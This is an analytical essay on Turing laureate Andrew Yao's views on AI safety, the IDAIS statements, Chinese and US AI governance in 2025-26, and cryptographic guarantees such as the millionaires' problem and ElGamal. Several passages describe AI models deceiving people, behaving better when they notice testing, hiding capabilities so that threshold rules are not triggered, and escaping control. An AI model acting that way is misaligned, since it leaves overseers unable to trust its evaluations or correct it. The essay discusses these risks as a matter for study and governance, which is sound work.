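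In May 2026, China issued guidelines for AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Of the Chinese measures reported by The Straits Times, these are the closest to the shutdown demand from Ditchley. However, the guidelines concern operational failures, and the newspaper doesn't report any requirement like the proof of safety before release that the Dialogues have wanted since 2023.

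### Xi and the Party journal

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency-response systems, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for international limits on AI. This was Xi's first known mention of the loss of control of AI, and his call was in line with the Venice statement.

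Xi may have meant something broader, though. DigiChina's *Forum* points to an essay on AI published the day before the speech in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal. According to DigiChina, the Party seems to be moving towards a definition of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. The essay shares more vocabulary than policy with the Dialogues, because a government could pursue that aim by regulating how people use chatbots, without testing whether a model deceives its makers.

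Members of the group have access to senior leaders. Concordia AI reports that before the 2025 conference, Yao and Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. The official account of the meeting mentions safety but no particular risk. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, briefed the whole Politburo on AI that April. In July he too warned publicly that self-improving AI could escape control. Chinese leaders evidently also hear such warnings from people outside the Dialogues.

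### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments came closer to the Dialogues' proposals during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, when they set up regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the phrase does not necessarily mean superintelligence in the usual sense, AI that far outperforms all people at nearly everything.

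The Venice signatories had asked national authorities to report incidents to one another, and this channel is a modest version of that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Thorbecke recalls that during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and they declined the call.

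On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they discussed superintelligence but did not go into a definition. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The two leaders also agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work.

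The case for the Dialogues' influence is weakest here. Neither September announcement mentions them, and none of the five Beijing red lines deals with who makes military decisions. Recent incidents are a simpler explanation for the talks. The governments agreed on the channel only two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and the title of AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) makes a similar connection. Other unofficial meetings had also discussed similar issues. In July 2025, for example, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and several Oxford and Tsinghua institutes held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination. If private experts did help bring about the incident channel, the Dialogues would deserve only part of the credit.

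### Concern without a slowdown

The organisers and participants have claimed more. Ya-Qin Zhang, for example, said that China's government had used the statements. Singer and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the CnAISDA group "may be influencing" China's leaders but is a minority within a policy community concerned mainly with development and competitiveness.

Many Chinese policymakers seem to regard AI as dangerous but governable, and safety as a condition for moving fast. Ding Xuexiang, then China's top science official, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver who can't rely on the brakes can't accelerate with confidence. In September 2026, Chen Yixin listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime, while Beijing was rejecting American calls to slow down (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow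 development*). Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees the calls as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "feel the risks" that worry their American rivals.

The IDAIS signatories have never asked for a general slowdown, so China's refusal does not directly contradict their statements. They have asked that a developer be required to stop if it cannot show that its system is safe, which could have the same effect on a particular company. China has accepted much of their description of the danger, and its official warnings have moved closer to theirs since 2024, but neither China nor the United States has accepted the requirement to stop.

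## What Yao says in his own name, and what else he has signed

Yao's talks and interviews are better evidence of his own views than the IDAIS statements, though reporters usually quote only a few sentences from each. Together, those sentences form an argument drawn from his own field, theoretical computer science.

### The missing guarantee

Yao set out the argument on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main annual AI conference, the day after the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai ended. According to a short newswire report, *Yao Qizhi* (2025), he said that AGI is coming faster than people had imagined and will have many commercial uses. He said this makes safety more important, because AI, "unlike traditional algorithm design", comes with no theoretical guarantee that it is safe. He also said that AI may be smarter than people once AGI arrives, and so hard to control, but he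 attributed this view to AI experts. Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, reports that Yao was more hopeful in an interview at the same conference. He said that nobody can predict how AI will change society, but people everywhere can live better if its safety is well governed.

Four months earlier, at a press conference at Tsinghua on 21 March 2025, he had made a similar observation but drawn a happier conclusion. He said that large models had brought an unexpected new ability without the complex mathematical foundations that research in mathematics or physics needs. According to 樊 and 苏 (2025), in *图灵奖得主姚期智院士*, he thought this made it easier for young people to do leading work in AI. The lack of deep theory also means that nobody can prove much about the systems they build.

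Yao's "millionaires' problem", how two people can compare their wealth without revealing it to each other, shows what a guarantee looks like. 陳 (2026), in *知彼知己–姚期智–圖靈獎的中國人*, credits the problem with founding the field of secure multi-party computation. The comparison with AI is only an illustration, and Yao did not make it in the reported remarks.

Suppose Alice has *i* million and Bob has *j* million, both whole numbers from 1 to 10. Alice has a cipher that anyone can use to encrypt a number but only she can decrypt. Yao's 1982 solution works roughly like this:

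1. Bob picks a large random number *x*, encrypts it to get *k*, and sends Alice *k* − *j*.
2. Alice decrypts the ten numbers from *k* − *j* + 1 to *k* − *j* + 10. The *j*-th result is *x*, but all ten look random to her, so she cannot tell which one it is.
3. She divides each result by the same random prime and keeps the remainders. She adds 1 to every remainder after the *i*-th, then sends Bob the prime and the list.
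4. Bob looks at the *j*-th number on the list. If it is the remainder of *x*, Alice has at least as much as he does. If it is one more, he is richer. He tells her the answer.

Alice learns nothing else, because the number she received fits any value of *j* about equally well. Bob knows only *x*, so to find out which of the other remainders Alice changed, he would have to decrypt numbers without her key. The guarantee depends on the stated assumptions that the cipher is secure and that both people follow the steps, so it does not protect Alice if Bob lies in step 4.

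Nobody can yet do the same for a large language model. A proof would need an exact definition of the harm to exclude, and "loss of control" is far vaguer than "Bob learns *i*". The proof would also have to cover a system whose billions of weights were set by training, not written by a programmer.

Yao's contrast makes traditional software look slightly better than it is. Most commercial programs also lack proofs, and many fail. But their engineers can usually find the faulty line and say what it was supposed to do, which engineers often can't do with a large model.

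### Deception and the limits of testing

An AI model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which a drug can't do. This weakens an argument a developer could make, that good tests should be enough for AI because regulators approve medicines on the evidence of trials, without a theoretical guarantee.

In June 2025, a month before the Shanghai statement, Yao warned that large models will start to deceive people when they are intelligent enough. He also said that existential risks need attention. MIRI quotes the warning from Vanessa Cai's report in the South China Morning Post of 24 June 2025.

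This is a stronger claim than the one he signed in July. The Shanghai signatories described *some* existing systems, whereas Yao predicted that deception will come with intelligence. The simulations by Xu Wei's team give his prediction some support, since models that reasoned better often behaved worse. But a pattern across 12 models doesn't show that deception is inevitable. Intelligence makes a model better at deceiving people, but whether it tries to also depends on how its developers trained it.

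If Yao is even partly right, tests cannot fully make up for the missing theory. In July he called safety governance "long-term, systematic and theoretical work" but also said that AGI was arriving sooner than expected, so AGI could easily come before that work is done. The reports of his WAIC remarks don't include any proposal for what developers should do in the meantime. The texts he has signed say that developers should not build or release a dangerous system until they can show that it is safe.

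### What theory can still protect

A year later, on 19 July 2026, Yao gave a talk at WAIC on the power of AI and its limits. 胡 (2026), in *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具*, reports that he called AI a Turing machine with a large set of data added. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer.) However much data it has, it can't solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every possible program whether it will stop or run forever. Yao gave two examples of barriers that he said AI cannot break, the ElGamal encryption system and quantum key distribution, which uses the laws of physics to protect the exchange of a secret key. He said that clarifying such limits is crucial to governing AI safely. 香港中通社's *中國學者姚期智：量子AI將成全新認知工具* (2026) gives the same two examples.

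The halting problem offers little reassurance by itself, because an AI system could do great harm without solving it. It also limits the people who inspect AI, since by a related theorem no general method can decide for every program whether its output will ever have some forbidden property. Proofs about particular programs are still possible. Anyone who wants a guarantee must therefore design a system so that a proof exists, which is a good argument for the "safe by design" research that the Shanghai signatories wanted.

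ElGamal is a better example, with some qualifications. The receiver picks a secret number *a* and publishes *gᵃ*, where *g* is a number known to everyone. The sender picks a random *b* and sends *gᵇ* along with the message multiplied by *gᵃᵇ*. The arithmetic is done in a finite group, chosen so that nobody can easily work back from *gᵃ* to *a*. Cryptographers have proved that an eavesdropper who learns anything about the message must be able to tell *gᵃᵇ* from a random number. They believe that no ordinary computer can do this efficiently, but they have not proved it.

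Both outlets report Yao as saying that such systems have been proved to resist attack by *any* computer system, including AI. That is too strong, since a person or an AI system might find a fast method that nobody has thought of. Shor's algorithm of 1994 is already a fast method for quantum computers, and would break ElGamal, one of Yao's own examples, on a large enough machine. In the same talk, Yao looked forward to AI that runs on quantum computers and predicted notable progress within five to ten years. Quantum key distribution doesn't have this weakness, but it protects only the exchange of keys, so it wouldn't stop an AI system from persuading an employee to hand over a password.

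Still, the talk points to a way for Yao's field to contribute to AI safety. Researchers can prove things about the barriers around an AI system even if they don't understand the system and can prove very little about it.

Yao had proposed such a barrier in December 2025, at a forum for scientists in Tengchong, in south-west China. According to *Scientists Discuss Future of Science and AI* (Sun and Zhao, 2025), he warned that people could use large language models to help make harmful DNA sequences. He suggested combining biology with cryptography to screen DNA orders while preserving privacy.

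This is close to the millionaires' problem. A company that makes DNA wants to check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Its customers don't want to reveal their designs, and publishing the list would give attackers a set of recipes. In one possible system, the customer's software scrambles short pieces of the order, and a screening server adds a secret key. The two sides can then compare coded fragments and learn only whether any match. The method would work no matter how clever the AI that designed the sequence was, as long as the sequence resembled something on the list. It would fail against a new kind of pathogen, or if the supplier didn't screen its orders. The IDAIS signatories took up DNA screening four months later in London.

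### Yao the enthusiast

Press coverage of Yao's other appearances at WAIC in July 2026 was mostly about opportunity. China Newsweek's *知名院士，发出警醒* ("Noted academician sounds a warning", 2026) describes his conversation on 18 July with Gilles Brassard, a founder of quantum cryptography. Yao said that AI in five years would be utterly different from today's. He warned researchers that AI can produce surprising results in almost any field but will also keep raising the standard for what is worth publishing. Even MIT and Tsinghua could fall behind, he said, if their staff and students adapt too slowly.

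The next day he told China's state broadcaster that the country's AI industry was among the world's leaders. 央视财经's *姚期智：中国AI产业领跑全球姚期智院士说AI将彻底改变科研* (2026) reports that he expected AI to transform research within two or three years, with people competing as teams of a person and their AI tools. He was also sure, as 胡 reports, that AI would not replace an Einstein in the foreseeable future. He reasoned that current models could not create new concepts or turn a concrete problem into an abstract one, but judgements of this kind have tended to become outdated quickly.

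These reports don't mention loss of control. That is only weak evidence that he changed his mind, because the forums were mostly about science, and in the same month he presented work on testing frontier models at CnAISDA's closed meeting. But a Chinese reader who followed him only through coverage of the conference would have seen him as a champion of AI for science, and might not have known that he had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence nine months earlier.

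### The Science paper

The most detailed text Yao has put his name to outside IDAIS is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues published in *Science* in May 2024. Yao is the third of 25 authors, and all four scientists who convened IDAIS are among them. A first version appeared online in October 2023, a week before the press release with the Ditchley statement.

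They argue that companies are moving towards AI systems that act on their own and pursue goals, and that neither safety research nor government is keeping up. They warn that if this continues, it could lead to an irreversible loss of human control and even human extinction. Their plan covers both research and government.

They want large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The Ditchley statement asks for the same share, which is unsurprising since it involved some of the same people at around the same time. They are more specific than the statement about what the money should fund, including methods to make models honest, understand their inner workings and test them for dangerous abilities. That detail would make it somewhat harder for a company to reach the target by relabelling its ordinary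 work.

They propose that governments set up expert institutions that can act quickly, require registration of frontier systems and reporting of incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Developers should have to make a safety case, with the burden of proof on them. Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict their autonomy, and halt work on them if worrying abilities appear.

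Their most useful idea is that rules should tighten automatically when AI reaches agreed levels of capability, and relax if progress turns out to be slow. Sceptics and pessimists can both accept such a rule, because the sceptics expect its strict parts never to apply. Governments also avoid having to argue over new rules each time a model improves. The weakness is that someone must measure the capabilities, and a model that hides what it can do would not trigger the rule. The Venice signatories proposed similar thresholds four months later.

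The paper has 25 authors, so we can't tell which proposals came from Yao. But co-authoring a scientific paper means taking more responsibility for its argument than signing an open letter does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, lists Yao as a senior adviser. It surveys the evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so his role doesn't tell us which policies he favours.

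### Public calls, signed and unsigned

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known warning about AI, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Yao was not among the initial signatories, though Zeng Yi did sign, as MIRI records. Yao's absence is probably weak evidence of his opinions, because by that October he had put his name to both the Ditchley statement and the first version of the Science paper.

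In September 2025 he signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the annual gathering of world leaders at the United Nations. The signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They don't list the red lines, which allows people with different fears to sign but leaves governments the hardest part of the work. The Beijing statement lists five red lines but sets no deadline. By early December 2026, the closest the United States and China had come to such an agreement was their promise in November to establish "minimum guardrails".

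The *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is the most radical text Yao has signed. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, organised it. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

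DIGITIMES describes the text as a call for a pause. The description is understandable because the prohibition could end, but a pause usually has an end date, and this prohibition could last forever if scientists never agreed. The outlet names Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with Zhang Peng of Zhipu, which less than a year later was raising money for a self-training AI system.

The statement goes further than anything from IDAIS. The Dialogues' signatories ask each developer to prove that its system is safe. Under the prohibition, a developer with a convincing proof would still have to wait for scientific consensus and public support. The statement's signatories don't specify who would judge either condition, how large a majority makes a consensus, or whether the public means voters in one country or worldwide.

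### AGI as a goal

Days after signing, Yao said that AGI is a goal worth researchers' attention and that they will eventually reach it. This can easily seem to contradict what he signed.

On the usual definitions, AGI only matches people, while superintelligence far outperforms them. The statement prohibits only superintelligence, so a researcher can sign it and still work towards AGI without contradiction. The prohibition is also conditional, so even someone who hoped for superintelligence one day could sign the statement if they thought that nobody yet knew how to build it safely. Yao's complaint about missing guarantees is a good reason to think that nobody does.

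AGI and superintelligence may be hard to keep separate. An AGI that could do the work of AI researchers might help to build something much more capable, and its developer could run thousands of copies at once. At WAIC in July 2025, Yao had passed on the experts' view that AI may become smarter than people once AGI arrives. If that happens quickly, research that leads to AGI also leads most of the way to the superintelligence he wants to prohibit, and a ban that starts at superintelligence may start too late.

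His position is therefore consistent only if people can stop at AGI. The Beijing red line on self-improvement, which he also signed, could provide the stopping point. Together, his commitments allow research towards AGI, forbid AGI from taking over its own development, and rule out superintelligence until scientists and the public agree to it. This policy is coherent, but it needs a test for whether a system is approaching the line, and Yao has not proposed one for AGI or for superintelligence.
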